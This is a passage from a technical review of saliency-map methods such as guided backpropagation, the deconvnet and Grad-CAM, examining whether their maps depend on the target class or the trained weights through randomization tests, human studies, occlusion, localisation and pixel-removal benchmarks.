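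Guided backpropagation then applies the forward mask, which keeps the signal only where those channels were active. Two classes that favour different channels could get different pictures at this stage if the channels were active in different places. But the signal must still pass through many more backward ReLUs. The shortcuts do not bypass them, because in the standard design each of the 16 blocks ends with a ReLU after the shortcut rejoins the main path. Counting the ReLU near the input, every route back to the pixels passes through at least 17, slightly more than in VGG-16. It is therefore not surprising that the convergence test gave the same classification on both networks.

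### Networks without ReLUs

Many newer image classifiers use GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. It multiplies an input y by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than y. An input of 1 becomes 0.84 and an input of −1 becomes −0.16, so a negative input shrinks without disappearing. The derivative is 1.08 at y = 1, 0.5 at y = 0 and −0.08 at y = −1. GELU doesn't clearly divide units into active and inactive, so it has no forward mask of ones and zeros.

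Guided backpropagation therefore has no single definition in a GELU network. A program could clip the backward signal before multiplying by the derivative, afterward, or both, and the order matters because the derivative can be negative. A program that modifies only ReLU layers would change nothing and return the plain gradient, labeled as guided backpropagation.

The calculation for random filters can at least predict what the first of these versions would do. With clipping before the derivative, the output weights again have a positive average. The filters, each multiplied by the GELU derivative at its own response, average

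c² · (2 + s²) / [√(2π) · (1 + s²)^(3/2)] · y, where s = c|y|

This vector points towards the patch, as it did with the ReLU. For the patch (3, 4) with c = 1 it is (0.24, 0.32), which matches the ReLU result to two decimal places. For the fainter patch (0.3, 0.4) it is (0.19, 0.26), while the ReLU again gives (0.24, 0.32). A random GELU network should therefore also return a copy of the image for every class, keeping slightly more of the original contrast than the ReLU network does. This prediction is for one hidden layer with random weights and may not hold for a trained network.

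Vision transformers, which combine GELU with attention, differ more from the networks in the theory. They split the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and in each attention layer every patch takes in information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the image. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that some layers of such a network retain little or no spatial coherence. The recovery argument assumes that each filter's pattern returns to the patch that activated it, so it does not directly extend to vision transformers.

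That review used a vision transformer to test adapted versions of Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers. Williamson and colleagues swapped the target class on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses GELU, but only for their own method and methods related to Grad-CAM. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no class-swap test of guided backpropagation or the deconvnet on a network with GELU or attention.

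## Tests that replace trained weights with random ones

A method is weight-insensitive if its map stays nearly the same when random numbers replace some of the network's trained weights. Class insensitivity is a different property, because there the network stays fixed and only the target changes. The two are linked through the last layer, which calculates the score for class k from the values h in the layer below:

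S_k = v_k · h + b_k

All classes share h, so only the weights v_k and the constant b_k distinguish one class's score from another's. Changing the target from class k to class m sends v_m back instead of v_k. Randomizing the last layer sends back a random vector. In both cases, the masks, switches and weights in the layers below stay the same. If a method gives the same map for any vector in this position, it must give the same map for every class.

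A map can depend heavily on the weights of the lower layers without depending on the class at all. For example, the sum of a middle layer's feature maps is the same for every target class, but it would change if random weights replaced the filters that produced those maps.

### Randomizing layer by layer

The best-known test of whether maps depend on a network's trained weights comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map with a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and made the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a separate version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. A method fails if its maps stay similar to the original.

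The main tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, whose weights were randomized in 17 steps. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

They compared maps with Spearman rank correlation, calculated with and without the signs of the pixel values. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without. For ImageNet they added SSIM and a correlation between histograms of oriented gradients, which summarize the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels. To see how unrelated maps would score, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average scores were within 0.002 of zero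 on all four measures.

The plain gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed. In the results as first published, guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every layer had random weights. For an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail are unsuitable for debugging a model or explaining the relationship it has learned between inputs and outputs.

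### Shuffled labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of all the training images and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. The network could do this only by memorizing the labels, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Its score for "7" has no connection with the shape of a 7, so a map for that score should not look like the map from a normally trained network.

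Adebayo and colleagues reported that some methods' maps did not depend on the labels or the weights. The result for labels is harder to interpret than the one for random weights, partly because MNIST images show a digit on a background of zero-valued pixels. Several common methods multiply the gradient, or an average of gradients, by the pixel values, so their maps are zero across the background and show the digit's shape whatever the network has learned. Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the pixel values, but its masks can also reproduce the digit's outline.

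To memorize meaningless labels, the network must also tell the training images apart, so its early filters may still respond to strokes and corners. A method that mainly displays what those filters let through could give similar maps for both networks, and this would be because their lower layers are similar.

A milder experiment with wrong labels did not separate the methods. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. They compared its maps for the mislabelled images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, including the plain gradient. Scattered label errors may change a network too little for any map to reveal them.

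### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a classifier nor training data, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation map looked much the same as before. They warned of confirmation bias, because someone who expects a bird's outline to matter will readily accept a picture of the outline as an explanation. An edge detector would draw much the same outline without using the network.

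They also explained how edges can appear in the map of an untrained network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU, and a final step that adds up all the responses. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an area of even brightness, the ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the value changes.

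A single row of pixels can show the effect. We apply the filter (−1, 3, −1) and assume that the row continues unchanged beyond both ends.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain gradient map | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The map has the same value in both flat areas, although one is five times as bright as the other, and only the edge stands out.

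In this network the plain gradient and guided backpropagation give identical maps. Every response enters the final sum with a weight of +1, so the backward ReLU has no negative signals to remove. In a real classifier, signals of both signs reach the first layer, and in the plain gradient they can cancel along edges. The example therefore explains how a convolution and a ReLU can produce edges, but it does not show that a classifier's plain gradient detects edges.

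Nie and colleagues found that the resemblance between guided backpropagation and an edge detector is also incomplete. The background edges that guided backpropagation removes depend on the trained filters, so the map depends on at least some of the weights.

### The correction

Sixt and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test and got different guided backpropagation maps from the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical while random weights replaced the early layers. The bug affected both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM heat map.

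In a later erratum in their code repository, Adebayo and colleagues describe guided backpropagation as invariant to the higher layers, those nearer the class scores, but report that randomizing the lower layers distorts the maps. The X-ray example compared a trained network with one whose layers were all random, including the lower ones, so the bug may have produced that match as well.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still repeats the original claim, describing the guided backpropagation map as similar "all the way" through the randomization, even after a global change to the model.

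The correction changes little for class insensitivity, because the layers that still have no effect on the map include the last one, the only layer that separates the classes.

### Which layers shape the map

Earlier in 2018, Nie and colleagues had published evidence that the lower layers matter. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the first layer up to a chosen one and left the layers above it random. As they extended the trained part from the first convolutional layer to the eleventh, conv5-1, guided backpropagation removed more and more of the photograph. Loading trained weights into the remaining layers made almost no further difference.

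When only the layers up to conv5-1 keep their trained weights, the last two convolutional layers and all three dense layers are random. These five layers contain about 128 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights. Random numbers can therefore replace more than 90% of the weights, including every weight that distinguishes the classes, without changing the guided backpropagation map much.

They also did the opposite, randomizing a single layer in an otherwise trained network. The effect depended on the layer's position:

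| Randomized layer | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer (conv1-1) | blurry |
| Fifth convolutional layer (conv3-1) | clean, with much of the background |
| Eleventh convolutional layer (conv5-1) | clean, without the background |

Nie and colleagues concluded that earlier convolutional layers influence the map more than later ones. They judged the maps by eye, but later measurements support their conclusion about the top of the network. Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from the last layer downward and compared the maps. Guided backpropagation maps stayed identical when only the last layer was random. The methods fell into the same two groups as in their comparison of random classes. In one group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after randomization reached the convolutional layers, while the other group's maps changed. The grouping was the same for ResNet-50.

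For some relevance methods, randomizing the last layer occasionally reversed the sign of the whole map. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and an inverted copy of it, and kept the higher similarity score. Otherwise, a map with every outline in the same place could have counted as a large change because its sign had flipped.

Adebayo and colleagues (2020), a team that included several of the original test's authors, repeated the test on a different network, VGG-16. They treated the random weights as a bug that a developer might introduce by accidentally resetting part of a model. When the higher layers were random, the maps from guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and several relevance methods did not change, whether judged by eye or by SSIM and rank correlation.

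The 2020 paper also tested replacing the whole network. It compared maps of Fashion MNIST images from a network trained on those images with maps from three networks trained for other tasks. The table gives the average similarity over 190 images, with SSIM first and rank correlation second.

| Replacement network | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MNIST digits | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.51 |
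| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.63 / −0.05 | 0.82 / 0.08 |
| VGG-16 trained on ImageNet | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.25 |

By either measure, guided backpropagation maps changed the least. But their rank correlation fell to 0.08 for one replacement, so they are probably not completely independent of the network. SSIM may be high partly because the clothes are shown on a plain background, which leaves much of each map blank. The deconvnet's maps had barely changed when only the higher layers were random, but they scored low here, where the lower layers were changed too.

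### Pictures with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a sound method fail these tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too. ImageNet photographs with one centred object could cause the same problem.

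They express this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses, so comparing a trained network with a random one on that task's own images mixes the two influences. Their alternative fixes an image x and averages the effect over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The method depends on the network if the difference in brackets is large for some tasks, even if that difference is close to zero for ordinary digit recognition.

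Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For whole digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a network with random weights. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

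Another test used pairs of small ImageNet images, one from each of two groups of five classes. The correct label was always the class of the image from the first group, which included "espresso" and "banana". The second group included "baboon" and "payphone". After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In a pair labelled "espresso", both methods highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a network with random weights, and from the same ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, covered both images.

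Yona and Greenfeld give example maps without similarity scores, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The maps also agree with the erratum, since the networks compared could differ in every layer, including the lower ones.

None of these experiments tests class insensitivity. Yona and Greenfeld changed the network but never compared maps for two classes from the same network. In the paired-image experiment, "baboon" was not one of the network's classes, so there was no baboon score to backpropagate. If the convolutional layers had learned to suppress baboons and payphones, guided backpropagation would show the espresso for any of the five target classes. A stronger test would be to train one network to recognize both objects and make a map for each. The photographs of a dog and a cat described earlier provide that comparison, and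 their guided backpropagation maps hardly changed with the target class.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the randomization test, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. They do not recommend guided backpropagation based on these results.

The type of network can also affect the outcome. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested networks that draw boxes around objects. It used guided backpropagation, averaged over noisy copies of the image, to explain the coordinates of a box instead of a class score. When all the weights were random, the method failed the test on one detector, Faster R-CNN, but not on the others shown with it.

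### Noise passes the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the test scores maps. They found that guided backpropagation scored badly on the randomization test but did better than the plain gradient when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. They traced part of this conflict to noise.

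The SSIM formula contains the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero for unrelated noise. Binder and colleagues proved that if the average brightness of each patch is fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Since low similarity counts as success in this test, a program that drew random dots without using the network would get an excellent score. In the 2018 calibration, for example, random noise compared with gradient maps scored almost exactly zero on every measure.

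The objection undermines the plain gradient's good result. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, so they would change considerably after randomization even if they had not shown the evidence for a class before it. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomization from a method's noise, and so should not be used to rank methods.

However, noise lowers the similarity between maps, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation's maps stay too similar after the weights are randomized. The objection therefore removes a reason to trust the plain gradient but does not make guided backpropagation more trustworthy.

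Researchers still use low similarity between maps made before and after randomization as evidence for a method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a vision transformer from its deepest layers downward, found that the rank correlations between the maps were low, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. The result suggests that the maps depend on the weights, but it cannot establish that they highlight the right regions.

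### What randomization leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also object that even faithful maps should keep some similarity when only the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers still process the image as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization.

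In one test, VGG-16 was kept unchanged up to layer 12 and the rest of the network was randomized with five different seeds. In the relevance maps from before and after randomization, faces, a hat and the outline of a fish stood out, while a lake, grass and areas of skin stayed faint. Maps made directly from the activations at layer 12 already had much of this pattern.

This argument explains why the blank areas should stay blank, but not why the pattern should stay the same where the lower layers respond. Suppose those layers respond with a strength of 2 to both the cat and the dog in a photograph, and not at all to the lawn. The table shows how much each part of the photograph contributes to the "tabby" score with a trained last layer and with a random one.

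| Last layer | Weights for cat and dog | Cat | Dog | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1, −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Random | −0.3, 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Suppose an image shows a cat and a dog on a lawn. The cat raises the trained network's score and lowers the random network's, while the dog does the opposite. The lawn should be blank in both networks' maps. If a method gives the same map for both networks, it has lost the information about which animal supports the score.

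Networks with shortcut connections complicate the test further. Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores still correlated with their original values, because the shortcuts carried much of the signal around the random layer. When the network's behaviour changes little, a faithful map should also change little, so an unchanged map from a ResNet is not necessarily a failure. This reasoning does not apply to the VGG-16 results, because VGG-16 has no shortcuts, or to the last layer of a ResNet, which the signal cannot bypass.

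The last layers may also matter less for some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the whole brain is affected, so no part of the image supports a competing answer. A map that depends only on the lower layers could still mark useful features in such scans. But if a software error reset the last layer's weights, the predictions would become useless while the guided backpropagation map would look the same.

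## Tests with human viewers, object outlines and pixel removal

The class-swap and randomization tests compare one map with another. Other tests compare a map with something else, such as viewers' answers about it, the outline of an object, or the accuracy a network loses without the highlighted pixels. Guided backpropagation does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Few of them check whether a map shows the evidence for one class and not another.

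### Naming the class from its map

In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues tested whether people could tell a map's target class by looking at it. They fine-tuned VGG-16 and AlexNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labelled objects, and chose photographs containing exactly two of the labelled categories. For each of 90 pairs of a photograph and a target category, they made one map with each of four methods, for a total of 360 maps.

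On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 43 workers chose which of the two categories each map depicted. Every map received nine answers, so each method received 810. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM (Guided Grad-CAM) | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

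With guided backpropagation, people were right 44% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would rarely produce a result this far from 50% if all 810 answers were independent, but nine people judged each map, and they probably tended to agree. If they always agreed, the study would have only 90 independent results and a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so guessing could easily produce 44%.

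The choice of targets could also push the result below 50%. Suppose guided backpropagation maps show a large dog and a small chair equally well whichever is the target, and most people answer "dog". They will be right when the target is the dog and wrong when it is the chair. If the study included both targets for every photograph, overall accuracy would be exactly 50%. If it included only one, accuracy would depend on how often the target was the more prominent object. The full paper can be read as describing maps for both categories, but a shorter paper on the same work, by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), describes maps for one of the two.

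An accuracy of 44% is no evidence that viewers could find the target class in a guided backpropagation map. It also doesn't show that the maps reliably point to the wrong object, in which case viewers could do better than chance by reversing their answers.

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the deconvnet is more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation, although its maps look worse. The 9-point difference would be convincing with 810 independent answers, but not with 90. The deconvnet's score of 53% is also close to chance. The 61% for the Grad-CAM versions is about two standard errors above 50% even with only 90 independent answers, so it probably reflects a real improvement. It is still modest, since people would score 61% if they recognised the target in 22% of the maps and guessed for the rest.

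Noise matters less in this study than in the L2 comparisons, because a person would see the same dog in two noisy maps of it. But the plain gradient was not among the four methods, so the study doesn't settle how much gradient maps depend on the target class.

### Choosing the better network

In a second study, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers to compare two networks by their maps. VGG-16 was more accurate on PASCAL than AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The workers saw one map from each network, together with the predicted category, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not judge the networks by their predictions.

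Guided backpropagation scored 1.00 on average, which corresponds to "slightly more reliable", and Guided Grad-CAM scored 1.27. Guided backpropagation maps therefore helped people pick the better network, although they had not helped people name the class.

The two results are compatible because the maps depend on the convolutional filters, which differ between the networks. VGG-16's filters may produce clearer pictures, and people may trust a network more when its pictures are clear. With only one pair of networks, the study cannot show whether people judged reliability or preferred one network's style of picture. A useful control would be a VGG-16 with a random last layer. Its guided backpropagation maps would look the same as the original's, so people who saw only the maps would have no reason to rate it lower.

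### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also masked each image one patch at a time, recorded how much the network's score changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the map's intensity in each patch. The table gives averages over 2,510 PASCAL photographs.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
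| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

Selvaraju and colleagues took this as evidence that the Grad-CAM methods are more faithful to the network. But all three correlations are low. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is about 3% for guided backpropagation and 7% for Guided Grad-CAM.

A map can correlate positively with occlusion results without depending on the class. Covering the main object usually changes the score more than covering the background, so even a map that outlines the object for every class should agree with occlusion to some extent. A more informative test would compare each map with the occlusion results for its own class and for another class in the photograph. If the method is class-sensitive, the map should agree better with the results for its own class.

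Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because masking a patch makes the photograph unlike anything in the training set, and the score may change partly for that reason.

### Outlining the foreground object

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how well the maps locate objects, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the foreground object. They passed each photograph through a network and made a map for the highest class score. They then gave the map to GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background by colour, and compared the result with the human outline. As a baseline, they replaced the map with a blob in the shape of a bell curve, which was the same for every photograph.

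The main measure is intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It equals 100% for a perfect match. The second measure is the percentage of pixels that the program correctly assigned to object or background.

| Method | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 | Correct pixels, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.45 |
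| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 56.25 | 83.29 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 | 76.52 |
| Fixed blob | 46.27 | 46.27 | 78.97 |

The plain gradient and DeSaliNet did about equally well. Both came close to the 57.3 scored by an earlier method that needed much more supervision, including boxes around the objects in 60,000 training images. The deconvnet barely beat the blob on overlap and did worse than it on correct pixels. This fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's observation that the deconvnet's response to class scores is nearly uniform across the photograph.

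GrabCut reduces the differences between maps because it can turn a rough guess into a good outline. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that it greatly improved even the blob. They suspect it works better with a diffuse map than a sharp one, since a map that marks only an object's edges can leave holes in the middle. This may be why DeSaliNet's sharper maps had no advantage over the gradient.

The photographs came from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 that the networks had learned. The other 230 had no class score, so the highest score for those photographs belonged to some other class. The good overall results suggest that the maps could still locate these unfamiliar objects, and therefore that locating an object does not require the right target class.

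The masks and switches from the forward pass can explain this, because they favour the places where the network detected patterns, whatever the target class. Someone can therefore use the map to cut out the object without knowing which class those patterns supported.

### Why one object per photograph hides the fault

A map that ignores the class can look correct in a photograph with one object, but the error becomes visible when there are two. Suppose a dog and a cat each cover 20% of a photograph, and a method outlines both animals whichever class it starts from. Its map scores 100% for overlap with an outline of the whole foreground, but only 50% with an outline of the dog, because half of the area it highlights is cat. If the photograph contained only the dog, the method would score 100% on both comparisons.

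Sixt and colleagues give another reason, besides single-object datasets, why researchers took so long to notice the problem. Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so people can easily blame the network for a strange one. If a map for "tabby" highlights a dog, a viewer may conclude that the network has confused the two animals, even though the method would have highlighted the dog for any class.

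Localisation tests can reveal that a method's maps barely change with the target class, provided each map is scored against one object at a time. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to test Grad-CAM, the target is one labelled object in a scene, and the map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on that object. If a method's brightest point never moves, it can score a hit for only one of two separate objects. Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for the network's top five predictions and gave credit if a map stayed weak for a class that was absent from the photograph. A method that produces equally strong maps for every class would fail that part of the test.

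### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map marks the pixels that matter, removing them should make the image harder to classify. Running the same network on the altered images is a poor test, because the network never saw images with holes during training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which trains a new network on the altered images.

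ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a method's map and replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour. A new network then learns from the altered training images and classifies the altered test images. The lower its accuracy, the better the method scores. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks in each case. They also tested two rankings that don't use the network, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector.

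When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore happened because the images looked unfamiliar, not because they had lost information.

The next table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

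| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |

All three methods generally did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues state that this was true at every level of removal, but their detailed results contain exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. On ImageNet, for example, removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy to 72.29%, compared with 72.65% for random removal.

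On Birdsnap, the new network was more accurate after removal of the 90% of pixels ranked highest by guided backpropagation than after removal of the top 10% (59.76% against 58.47%). The signs of the pixel values may explain this. No backward ReLU follows the final step to the pixels, so a guided backpropagation map contains both positive and negative values, and both can lie along the object's edges. Ranking the values from highest to lowest puts strongly negative pixels last, so the remaining 10% would include many pixels from the bird's outline, which could help the new network recognise the species. Squaring the values first puts strong pixels of either sign at the top of the ranking. Hooker and colleagues found that this improved guided backpropagation's result by 8.43 points at 90% removal, and that the squared versions of all three methods slightly outperformed the random ranking.

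### Why ROAR does not identify class-insensitive methods

Sixt and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients do about equally badly on ROAR, although the backward signal converges only in guided backpropagation. The two methods also performed similarly in later tests on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, whether they were ranked by guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP. Removing pixels by Grad-CAM's ranking did reduce accuracy, as it did in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), where Integrated Gradients again did poorly.

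A version of guided backpropagation had one of the best scores in the original benchmark. Hooker and colleagues made maps for 15 noisy copies of each photograph, squared them and averaged them. With 90% of the pixels removed, the new network's accuracy on Birdsnap was 5.21% for guided backpropagation and 12.40% for the plain gradient. On ImageNet the order reversed, with 15.53% for guided backpropagation and 11.09% for the gradient. Squaring and averaging add no information about the target class, so if the maps for two classes are nearly the same for every noisy copy, the averages should be nearly the same too.

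ROAR cannot detect whether a method's maps change with the target class because it uses only one map per image, computed for one target. Suppose one method highlights a bird for every class, and another highlights it only when the target is the bird's species. If both compute their maps for that species, ROAR removes the same pixels and gives both methods the same score.

The shape of the removed area also affects the score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when half of each photograph was removed as scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when half was removed as a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can largely make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole.

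ROAR therefore gives better scores to blurry maps, which remove pixels in clumps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring lowered accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blur uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about how the network made its decision.

They also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. Their example has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first pixel. The network may rely on either pixel, and the original map highlights the one it uses. A processing step replaces this map with one that always highlights the first pixel. Removing that pixel destroys all the information about the label, so the score improves, but the new map is the same for every network.

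Song and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, but it produces the kind of fine-lined map that this bias penalises. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful averaged maps removed whole objects, whereas the single maps removed pixels scattered across the image. The shape of guided backpropagation's lines may therefore contribute as much to its poor score as their position does, and the excellent score of its averaged version is weak evidence that the averaged version explains the decision.

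### Judging faulty models

In a user study for their 2020 work on finding bugs with maps, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and maps for the predictions. They rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason.

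The study used maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients, but not guided backpropagation. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models.

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

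Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model with a random top layer and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. They rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can often judge a dog's breed for themselves, and might rely more on maps in a task they know nothing about.

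The model with misleading backgrounds was harder to judge. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they rejected it less consistently, and some still recommended it.

These results suggest how a fault in guided backpropagation could go unnoticed. Users would reject a model with a random top layer because of its predictions, so they would have no reason to check whether its guided backpropagation map had changed.

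Adebayo and colleagues did test guided backpropagation on misleading backgrounds, but without human participants. They trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network then classified empty scenes as sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared each map with a reference made from the background region of the same method's map of the empty scene. The average SSIM was 0.82 for guided backpropagation and 0.83 for the plain gradient.

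This is weak evidence that guided backpropagation can reveal such a bug. An edge detector would also draw similar bamboo stems with and without the dog, so it would do well in this comparison. A stronger test would check whether the background fades from the map when the network has learned to use the animals instead.

### Medical images

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared several saliency methods on chest X-rays from a pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to randomized weights and labels, and its maps depended little on the network's architecture.

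*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) ran four tests on saliency maps, including those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Maps had to locate the abnormality, change when random weights replaced the trained ones, and stay similar in tests of repeatability and reproducibility. For the last two tests, the study compared the maps' structural similarity (SSIM) with a minimum of 0.5 and with the agreement between networks trained specifically to locate disease, which outlined collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) or drew boxes around signs of pneumonia.

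Repeatability matters because a doctor could not rely on a map that changed whenever someone retrained the network. But a method that mostly copies the X-ray would also give similar maps for different networks. A high repeatability score is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the map highlights the disease and depends on the trained weights.

None of the four tests changes the target class. A chest X-ray can show more than one disease, and a doctor may want to know which area supports "pneumonia" and which supports "pneumothorax". To test whether the maps can show this, a study would need X-rays with both conditions in different places, a network that scores both, and a separate map for each score.

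## Attempts to make the maps depend on the class

Researchers have tried two main ways to make these maps depend on the class. One is to multiply a guided backpropagation map by another map that changes with the class. The other is to subtract the map for competing classes from the map for the target class. Researchers developed the subtraction methods mostly for related backward rules, not for guided backpropagation.

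### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues took the first approach with Guided Grad-CAM. Its first factor is the Grad-CAM heat map for the target class c, in which the weight of each feature map Aₖ is the average derivative of the class score S_c over that map's Z positions:

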